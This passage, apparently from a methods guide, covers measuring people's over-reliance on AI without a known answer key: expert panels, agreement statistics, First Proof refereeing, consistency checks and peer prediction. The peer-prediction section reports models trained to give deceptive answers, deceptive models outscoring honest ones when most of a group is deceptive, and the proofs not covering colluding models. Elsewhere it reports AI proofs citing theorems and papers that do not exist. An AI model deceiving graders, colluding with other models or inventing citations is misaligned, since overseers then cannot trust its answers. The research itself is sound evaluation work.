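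Employees also need to know what will happen to their scores. Becker and colleagues note that baggage screeners in the United States must take extra training if their monthly detection rate falls below a set standard. Engineers who fear similar consequences may reject anything doubtful, which would lower their measured over-reliance without making them better at recognising errors. A research team can reduce this pressure by promising not to give individual scores to managers, if it can keep that promise.

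## Using a panel of experts as the reference answer

Some AI output, such as a new mathematical proof or a critique of a scientific paper, may have no later outcome to check it against and no correct original in which researchers could introduce errors. Researchers can then use a panel of specialists to produce the reference answer, either by pooling their individual judgements or by having them discuss the output and reach a shared one. To measure over-reliance, researchers take the outputs the panel rejected and calculate the share that participants accepted.

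Panels make mistakes too. Experts rated AI research ideas highly, for instance, but experiments testing those ideas did not support the ratings. A study that uses a panel therefore has to report how much its experts agreed and how it handled disagreements.

### The procedure

1. Write down what "correct" means for this task, including what experts should do with unclear cases.
2. Recruit at least three experts who have worked on the exact subject of the questions.
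3. Hide the participants' decisions from them and, where possible, the AI's answer.
4. Have each expert judge alone and record a verdict, a confidence level and the reasons.
5. Calculate agreement from these first verdicts.
6. Let the experts discuss the cases on which they differ.
7. Settle what remains by a rule chosen in advance, such as a majority vote or a senior expert's decision.
8. Keep the first verdicts, and report the reliance scores with and without the disputed cases.

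Someone with a doctorate in the right discipline may still not know the topic well enough for the second step. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts, most of them computer scientists, to judge AI-written reports on computer science questions. The experts were given some questions at random and chose or wrote others themselves. Their assessments changed with how well they knew the specific topic.

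Experts who know that an experienced engineer approved a program may check it less carefully for faults, which would make the engineer's reliance on the AI seem more appropriate than it was. When a question has a short answer, the researcher can easily hide the AI's answer, have the experts work out their own, and compare the two. Experts have to read a long proof to judge it, but the researcher can still hide which system wrote it.

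The last step guards against dropping every case the experts dispute. In Hwang and colleagues' study, an AI judge's scores for individual reports had a correlation of 0.25 with the experts' preferences, and the correlation rose to 0.36 when the researchers counted only the cases on which the experts agreed. Disputed cases are probably harder for everyone, so leaving them out of a reliance study would tend to make its participants look better too.

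### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two experts each judge the same 100 AI answers. Each passes 90 of them, and they give the same verdict on 86.

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 83 | 7 |
| Expert A fails | 7 | 3 |

Agreement of 86% sounds good, but chance alone would produce about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the experts achieved:

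κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

The low value matters for reliance because over-reliance depends only on the failed answers, and the experts agree on just 3 of those. A participant could accept the 7 answers that only Expert A failed and reject every other answer that either expert failed. Their over-reliance would be 70% with Expert A's verdicts as the key and 0% with Expert B's.

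Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. If π is the average share of answers that the experts pass, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), which is 0.18 here. The same 100 answers then score (0.86 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.83. Many people would call one of these scores poor and the other excellent, so researchers should publish the four counts in the table along with whichever measure they choose.

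Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of experts, missing verdicts and ratings on a scale:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A negative alpha means the experts' ratings of the same item differ more than ratings drawn at random from the whole set, which can happen when one expert is consistently harsher than another.

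### How far experts agree

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran a study close to the example above. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For each criticism, a scientist decided whether it was correct, then how significant it was and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. A second scientist independently judged 908 of the criticisms. The work took 469 hours, or about seven minutes per judgement.

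The two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. Kim and colleagues rely mainly on AC1, since kappa can be low just because nearly all the verdicts go one way. That is reasonable for comparing the average quality of reviewers. But if the two scientists judged similar shares of the criticisms correct, the published figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. An over-reliance rate based on one scientist's verdicts would therefore be unreliable.

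Experts disagree when checking facts as well as when judging criticisms. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience whether claims in AI answers about the news were true. Alpha was 0.39 on a test set of about 300 claims. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions with short, definite answers, yet its makers estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. This rate doesn't measure the share of wrong answers in the key, because the expert who disagrees may be mistaken.

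Agreement was lower still on mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with symptoms such as hopelessness or delusions. The psychiatrists used the same instructions and a calibrated scoring guide with eight factors. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. Intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. On one factor, alpha was −0.203. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong reference answer would matter most.

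Adding experts makes an average more stable. If the intraclass correlation for a single expert is 0.2, the average of n similar experts has a reliability of 0.2n ÷ (1 + 0.2(n − 1)), which reaches 0.8 with 16 experts. But in interviews, one of the three psychiatrists put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. An average over 16 experts who differ in this way would be easy to reproduce, yet it might describe a response that none of them would consider good.

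### Mistakes and differences of standard

Whether discussion can settle a disagreement depends on its cause. If one expert overlooked a false step in a proof, another can point to it, and the first will usually change their verdict. Discussion can also expose an unclear instruction. Wilde and colleagues had experts sort the sources cited in AI answers into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the researchers refined the guidelines, and it was 0.83 among new experts who had not helped develop them.

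The new experts sometimes agreed less well than the researchers had. On whether a news outlet was under state control, alpha was 0.93 for the researchers, on the items they had used to develop the guidelines, and 0.69 for the new experts, on different items. The change of items could explain some or all of the drop, but agreement among people who developed a rule together may also overstate how clear the rule is to others.

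In other cases the experts accept the same facts but apply different standards. Most of the disagreement over news claims was of this kind. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two fact-checkers could find the same statements by the same governments and still disagree about whether those governments amount to "most states". Wilde and colleagues had a senior expert decide such cases. This produces a consistent answer key, but in these cases the key reflects the standard the senior expert chose rather than an answer the others missed.

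The choice of grading policy can change a proof's grade. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two written policies for grading proofs. The policy for olympiad solutions treats the omission of a necessary, nontrivial argument as a substantial fault. The policy for expert-level proofs allows the same omission to count as minor if the proof states the claim and gives a coherent route to it.

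Suppose 40 of 100 proofs fail the strict policy and 20 of those also fail the lenient one. Participants accept 10 of the 20 proofs that fail both and all 20 that fail only the strict one. Over-reliance is 75% under the strict policy (30 of 40) and 50% under the lenient one (10 of 20). Both figures are correct, but participants have to know which standard applies. If the panel is strict and participants haven't been told, a difference in standards will look like misplaced trust in the AI.

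Researchers can ask each expert what would change their verdict, to find out whether the experts disagree about the facts or about the standards. An expert who answers "a proof of the second lemma" has a factual objection that somebody can check. If nothing about the case would change the verdict, the experts are applying different standards, and the study's organisers must choose one.

When experts differ in professional philosophy, as the psychiatrists did, any single reference answer would treat one philosophy as the truth. Researchers can instead score participants against each expert separately and report the range. If over-reliance is 30% by one psychiatrist's verdicts and 55% by another's, a hospital can look at the figure from the psychiatrist whose approach matches its own policy.

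Discussion can also create agreement for bad reasons. A senior professor may be more persuasive than a younger colleague who is right. If the panel's first verdicts had a kappa of 0.3 and its final ones were unanimous, readers need to know both.

### First Proof

Experts in research mathematics largely agree on what counts as correct, yet judging AI work in the field is still difficult. In February 2026, the organisers of the First Proof test ran its first round, releasing ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. They gave people a week to work on the problems, then published the solutions. They set no rules for taking part and did not grade the results.

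OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, the company initially believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but concluded it was incorrect after commentary from the organisers and analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought five other proofs had a high chance of being correct.

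People with a strong background in mathematics had thus come close to accepting a wrong proof from an AI. But we can't estimate an over-reliance rate from this episode. OpenAI's staff sometimes picked the best of several attempts, and they asked the model to expand some proofs after hearing from experts. Also, nobody collected separate verdicts under a common rule, so "likely correct" may have meant different things to different people.

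The organisers ran the second round as a proper panel study. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages that an independent expert had checked. They ran four AI systems on the problems themselves. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and check their work. Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade the systems' 39 proofs.

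The proofs carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so referees didn't know which system had written which. At least two referees judged each proof. They could ask each other to clarify a mathematical point, but had to reach their own verdicts. They chose between four grades:

- Essentially flawless, when any objection concerns only style.
- Minor revisions, when somebody can readily correct the few errors.
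- Major revisions, when a flaw needs significant work to repair.
- Reject, when the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The line between minor and major revisions mattered most because it separated a pass from a fail. When some referees asked where it lay, the editors told them to call a gap minor if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated lower than minor revisions, however badly written it was. An editorial board then read the reports, gave each proof a single verdict and published its reasoning.

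| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because a technical fault prevented it from answering one problem. Across the four systems, 17 of the 39 proofs passed. The test for minor revisions still left some answers borderline, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as six or seven out of ten.

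The referees' reports show why the experts needed such close knowledge of the subject. ChatGPT's proof for problem 5, on random processes, was presented as complete, but it skipped the central difficulty by citing a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a set of probability zero. The editors commented that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. On problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, but the cited paper contains no such theorem. The AI proofs tended to treat routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, so a reader who judged them by how thorough they looked could easily be misled.

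Some doubts were about facts. One referee questioned a step in a proof for problem 2, but the step follows from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. Other doubts were about standards. A proof for problem 8 relied on a "fact" that appears nowhere in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether the proof needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The editors chose rejection. This choice would not have affected a study of reliance, since both grades count as fails.

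The human solutions could not have replaced the referees, because an answer could be acceptable without matching them. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5 took a different route from the human one and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Problem 9 asked for a formula with a combinatorial meaning, and three systems gave different correct answers, none matching the human one. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. The human solution covered only probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶ in the range where the inequality is hard to prove, and ProofCouncil passed with a partial answer that covered other values.

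A cheaper method is to have an AI compare the final answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used a language model to grade another system's results on later First Proof problems against the published answers, and noted that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. When a problem asks for a proof of a given statement, every attempt can end with the right statement, so comparing final answers can't detect a false proof.

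Proper refereeing takes a lot of expert time. Thirty referees working for two days comes to about a day and a half per proof. In an article from the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the round's main findings.

In the third round, in October 2026, about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). In the second round, "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical gap or a correct proof that failed to credit its sources. Separate scores suit reliance studies better, because a participant who accepts a correct proof with poor citations has not been misled about the mathematics.

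Correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A system that submitted nothing scored zero, so declining was better than submitting a bad proof. ProofCouncil got 9 of the 10 problems right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 7, a harness called MerLean got 4, and Anthropic's Siege got 3. Humanize, built on a model that anyone can download, got none. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right, so declining half the problems did not make its submissions especially dependable, although five is a very small sample.

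First Proof (2026) presented the results as an improvement on the second round. They probably reflect better systems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the grading rules changed.

Nobody in these rounds had to decide whether to rely on an AI's proof, but the organisers published the proofs, the referees' reports and the verdicts, so researchers could use them to study that decision. They could give the second-round proofs to mathematicians who haven't seen the results, ask them to accept or reject each one, and score their decisions on the 22 proofs that failed and the 17 that passed. Several systems attempted each problem, so a participant could judge both a passing and a failing proof of the same statement.

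The resulting rates would apply to hard problems, because the organisers chose problems that several models had failed to solve in a 30-minute trial. Errors were therefore probably more common than in everyday mathematical work with AI. For the third round, participants could also state how confident they were in each proof, since the panel scores correctness on a scale.

### Experts who use AI themselves

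Experts increasingly use AI in their work, and they may use it when they judge for a panel. If they consult the same system that advised the participants, its mistakes can enter the answer key.

Suppose an AI gives wrong advice on 20 questions. Ten of the errors are convincing, and participants accept 9 of those and 6 of the other ten. True over-reliance is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. But if the experts consult the same AI and accept the ten convincing errors as correct, only the other ten count as wrong, and measured over-reliance is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Participants who correctly rejected a convincing error are marked as under-reliant.

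Agreement statistics won't reveal that experts have copied an AI's mistakes. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If all three copy an AI that is right 90% of the time, they agree on every answer, but the vote is right only 90% of the time.

The danger is probably greatest when experts work outside their exact speciality, because they have less knowledge to test the AI's answer against. A panel recruited from neighbouring fields to save money might therefore agree more and be wrong more often.

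Having the experts use a different AI from the participants helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers from different companies raised the same criticism about 21% of the time, against about 3% for pairs of human reviewers. This overlap is a reason not to treat two AI systems as independent experts. It doesn't establish that they make the same mistakes, because most of their criticisms were correct, and the limit of five points per AI may have pushed them all towards the most prominent issues.

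The simplest protection is to have experts give their first verdicts without AI, preferably in a supervised session. If that is unrealistic, for example because experts in the field now use AI for routine calculations, researchers can have the experts log what they asked it. Researchers can also assign a random half of the cases to experts working without AI. If the participants' over-reliance is much lower on the cases where experts could use AI, the experts may be sharing the AI's mistakes.

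Banning AI altogether would remove a useful check on the experts. Wilde and colleagues' AI judge marked as false more than 200 claims that experts had marked as true. A senior fact-checker reviewed these cases and found that in 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One of the claims was that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

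AI can therefore help find mistakes in an answer key after the experts have committed to their answers. But if the experts reconsider only the cases where the AI disagrees with them, every correction will move the key towards the AI's answers. They should also re-examine a random sample of the cases where it agrees, without knowing in which cases it agreed.

### When no expert can answer the whole question

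Some questions cross so many fields that no available expert can answer them. For example, a patient's symptoms might have four possible causes, one each in the heart, the lungs, the nerves and the immune system. A cardiologist may be unable to name the disease but still be confident that it isn't the heart condition.

A method called partitioned supervision uses such partial knowledge. For each question, the researcher picks one of the possible answers at random and asks a specialist in the relevant field whether they can rule it out. If they can't because it is the right answer, the researcher picks another at random. This produces one answer known to be wrong for each question, and every wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

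Let K be the number of possible answers, A the AI's accuracy and m the share of questions on which the experts happened to rule out the AI's answer. They never rule out a correct answer. If the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, so the chance that the experts ruled out that one is 1 ÷ (K − 1). Therefore:

m = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1) × m

Suppose each of 300 questions has four possible answers, and the experts ruled out the AI's answer on 30 of them. Then m is 0.1 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%, although nobody has established the right answer to most of the questions.

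The estimate is less precise than one from a full answer key. With 300 questions, its standard error is about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 with a full key, so the researchers would need almost four times as many questions for the same precision. With ten possible answers instead of four, they would need about twelve times as many.

The same verdicts can measure reliance. The 30 answers that the experts ruled out are in effect a random sample of the AI's wrong answers, of which there should be about 90. If participants accepted 18 of the 30, their estimated over-reliance is 60%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. If they rejected 60 of the AI's answers in total, including the other 12 that the experts ruled out, then about 12 × 3 = 36 of those 60 were wrong and 24 were right. The AI gave about 210 right answers in total, so estimated under-reliance is 24 ÷ 210,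 or 11%.

A researcher could instead always ask the specialist whose field covers the AI's answer. This would take fewer questions, but the specialists would soon realise they were judging the AI's choices. Random selection hides those choices, and researchers can reuse the verdicts to score participants' own first answers or another AI system.

The calculation depends on experts being able to rule out every wrong answer equally well. If a wrong answer is plausible enough for the AI to choose, experts may also hesitate to rule it out. They would then catch too few of the AI's errors, and the estimate of its accuracy would be too high. Researchers can test for this by including some questions with known answers and checking whether experts rule out plausible wrong answers as often as obviously wrong ones.

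## Scoring answers when no outcome will ever arrive

Nobody will ever observe how many Americans would have survived 2020 if the government had closed every school that August, so even experts can only estimate the number.

When a question's outcome will never be known, researchers who study how people use AI can still score the answers in two ways. They can test whether a set of related answers could all be true at once, or compare each person's answer with other people's. Both methods come from work on forecasting and on evaluating AI, and almost nobody has tried them in studies of reliance.

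### Answers that cannot all be right

Suppose an AI puts the chance that an event will happen at 0.6 and, in a separate conversation, puts the chance that it won't at 0.5. The two numbers should add up to 1, so at least one is wrong, although we can't tell which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

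Here the x's are questions and f(x) is the AI's answer to x. P is a relationship between the questions that a person can confirm, such as one being the negation of another. Q is the relationship the true answers must then have. If P holds but the AI's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" starts with chess, because programs play it far better than people do and no person can reliably check a program's rating of a position. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search that targeted failures found up to nine times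 as many as random sampling did, so passing a random set of checks is weak evidence that a strong system makes no such errors.

The forecasting tests used two older OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
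| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A forecast of the 100-metre record can't get slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together cut its negation failures to 2.9%, but its paraphrasing failures rose to 17.3%. So an AI that passes one consistency check after such prompting may be no more consistent in general.

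Consistency checks can also work where experts apply different standards. Lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail, but hardly any would accept that an extra crime should help a suspect get it. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one.

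### Whether consistency tracks accuracy

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who answers 50% to every question will pass the negation and paraphrasing checks without knowing anything about the future. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues therefore used questions with known outcomes to test whether more consistent AI forecasters were also more accurate (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024).

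They measured inconsistency by the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee. If a forecaster would pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on an event and 50 cents for a $1 bet on its opposite, the bettor can sell both for $1.10 and will have to pay out only $1. The measure itself assumes a market in which prices move as people trade. For an event with stated probability p and its opposite with stated probability q, the guaranteed profit is:

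V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The formula gives about 0.01 for 0.6 and 0.5, which is the level at which a check counted as failed. It gives about 0.057 for 0.99 and 0.11, which also add up to 1.10, because it weights a given gap more heavily near certainty.

The next table shows how strongly this measure correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive number means that less consistent systems were also less accurate.

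| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions, while the negation check's correlation had the wrong sign on one of them. An alternative measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations with Brier scores, 0.85 and 0.66. But the systems' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency and accuracy may therefore be linked partly because better models do better at most things, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only a limited range of systems.

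Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate about real outcomes. Researchers built one that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. It improved on the consistency checks it had adjusted for, but not reliably on others.

If the probabilities someone gives for an event and its opposite add up to 1 + d, subtracting d ÷ 2 from each lowers the average Brier score for the pair by d² ÷ 4, whether or not the event happens. For 0.6 and 0.5, that is an improvement of only 0.0025. By comparison, someone who gives a consistent 0.9 and 0.1 and turns out to be wrong scores 0.81.

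The correlations are also of limited use in a study of reliance because they compare whole systems. They might help a company choose between two AI forecasters, but they don't show whether a person was right to accept a particular forecast.

### Contradictions in a reliance study

Contradictions between an AI's answers can still bound how much a person over-relies on it. Suppose an AI answers "yes" both when asked if a law will pass this year and when asked if the year will end without the law passing. Exactly one of those answers is wrong. A researcher collects 100 such pairs and shows them to a person, who accepts both answers in 40 pairs, one answer in 50 and neither in 10.

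The AI gave 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. The person certainly accepted 40 of the wrong answers and may have accepted another 50, so over-reliance is between 40% and 90%. They certainly rejected 10 of the right answers and may have rejected another 50, so under-reliance is between 10% and 60%. These ranges apply only to questions on which the AI contradicts itself, which are probably harder than usual. This use of consistency checks is an untested proposal.

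*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether people treat a contradiction as a warning. The researchers gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with answers from an AI that was right half the time. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

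| Explanation given with a wrong answer | Participants who agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Consistent | 83.3% |
| Self-contradictory | 69.7% |
| None | About 73% |

People agreed less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but about seven in ten still accepted the wrong answer. These explanations were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge, so contradictions in a long technical report would probably be harder to notice.

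The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, and people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. No explanation for a correct answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject good advice because its explanation contradicted itself. A better test would insert contradictions into the explanations for a random half of the correct answers and a random half of the wrong ones.

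### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a way to reward careful answers to questions whose outcomes will never be known. Forecasters with good records work in two separate teams, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median forecast. If you expect the other team to be careful and honest, your best guess at its median is usually your best guess at the truth.

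A forecaster can also gain by being careless if everyone else is. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The argument for reciprocal scoring rules out the lazy answers by assuming that the prize is worth the effort, that at least one forecaster is certain to work hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

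Using private information, such as an article that nobody on the other team will find, may also cost you money. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%.

Their first experiment used ten questions about things like the weather and oil prices, with outcomes less than four weeks away. They assigned participants at random to different rules for winning a $100 prize, and added a small group of superforecasters. In the table, lower numbers mean smaller errors.

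| Group | People | Median error of the central estimate | Median error of the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People rewarded for matching superforecasters did about as well on the central estimates as people rewarded for matching outcomes, and slightly but significantly worse on the full range. Both groups did better than people whose prize didn't depend on accuracy.

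However, as Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, the participants were predicting a separate panel of superforecasters, whom they may have assumed to be close to the truth. The experiment did not test two teams predicting each other, so the result supports scoring people against a trusted panel more than scoring peers against each other.

The second study did use two teams, each with a dozen forecasters who had excelled in earlier tournaments. In August 2020 they estimated how many lives each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, although they had not communicated. They also forecast how many people in the United States would die from COVID-19 in 2020 if policy didn't change suddenly. Their combined median was 280,000, and the actual number was just under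 379,000.

If the other team's median was near 280,000, someone who correctly entered 379,000 would have earned less than someone who entered 280,000. The forecasters had not treated the true figure as unlikely, since it was close to the 75th percentile of their estimates. Still, the strong agreement about policies is little reassurance, because similar agreement about the death toll could have hidden an error of 99,000.

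A study of reliance could have people answer under the two-stage protocol while a separate team answers the same questions without AI. The researcher would then check whether the AI's advice moved people towards the team's median answer or away from it. Nobody has yet shown that such a score tracks appropriate reliance, so this proposal is also untested.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

A prediction market normally pays people once the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes one that pays without an outcome. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the outcome. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else's pay depends on how much closer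 they moved the market to that final forecast.

The measure of closeness is cross-entropy. If the final forecast is r and someone reported q, the cost is:

H(r, q) = −[r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q)]

If the final forecast is 0.8, the penalty is 0.500 for a report of 0.8, 0.526 for a report of 0.7 and 0.545 for a report of 0.9. Someone who moved the market from 0.7 therefore earns 0.026 if they moved it to 0.8 and loses 0.019 if they moved it to 0.9.

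The final forecaster has to know much more than the person being scored. Otherwise exaggerating can improve that person's score, because the penalty is smaller when both people agree confidently. If both say 0.8, the penalty is 0.500, but if both say 0.95, it is 0.199. Someone who believes 0.8 might therefore say 0.95, hoping to move the next person's forecast the same way. Hiding the report from the next person doesn't solve the problem, because people then score better by moving their forecasts towards what everyone believed at the start. With enough well-informed people between the person being scored and the final forecaster, one exaggerated report has little effect on the final forecast.

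Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. The proof needs five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational and indifferent to risk, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone starts from the same beliefs about how the evidence relates to the truth.
- Different pieces of evidence lead a person to different forecasts.
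- Once the truth is fixed, one person's evidence reveals nothing about another's.
- Each person's evidence is worth something, but no single piece is overwhelming.

The fourth assumption fails when forecasters all use the same AI. If ten people consult it, they all get the same mistakes from it, so the last forecaster knows less than one would expect from the number of forecasters.

The case for these markets rests on a proof, and nobody has tried them in a reliance study. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 related ways of rewarding honest answers without a known truth, and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any for practical use yet. One reason is that participants struggle to understand the rules, so the incentives can't do much. Some results are encouraging, though. In one experiment on unlikely events, scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved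 accuracy about as much as using the Brier score.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied a similar idea to AI models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, which can be much smaller, estimates how likely one of the answers is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is:

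ln P(answer after reading) − ln P(answer before reading)

The score is 0.92 if the estimated probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and −0.69 if it falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The idea is that an answer from a model that is accurate on the subject can help predict even the mistakes of less accurate models, while a misleading answer makes prediction harder.

One proof shows that if all the models have the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. A second proof allows these beliefs to differ within limits but requires many models drawn from the same population. Neither proof covers models that work together to deceive.

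The experiments covered 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of its size) on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model doing the predicting had only 0.135 billion parameters. In other tests, AI judges that graded answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100 times.

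The method was less dependable with other combinations of models. Across 36 combinations of a predicting model with an honest and a deceptive model, the honest model scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the combination. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

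The mix of models could also reverse the result. In groups of four, with a predicting model of 7 billion parameters, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. With a much smaller predicting model, honest models generally still scored better, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

Researchers could use these scores to choose which AI advises participants, or score participants' own written answers the same way. No reliance study has tried either use. If participants all copied one AI, their answers would be very easy to predict from each other, so they might score well without having judged anything.

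### Screening answers to unsolved questions

AI systems can also mark the answers directly. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They built validators, AI systems that look for reasons to reject a proposed answer. The main validator checked whether the answer addressed the question, then looked for factual and logical errors, and finally judged whether it was correct and complete. It repeated each check and passed an answer only if every verdict was favourable.

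The researchers tested the validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for which they had a key. The best version combined two AI models. Of the answers it passed, 40% were right, and it passed only about a quarter of all the right answers. The main validator used one model, and 31% of the answers it passed were right.

On the unsolved questions, 144 answers passed the main validator. People managed to check 91 of them and found 10 correct, or 11%. A common fault was citing a publication that doesn't exist.

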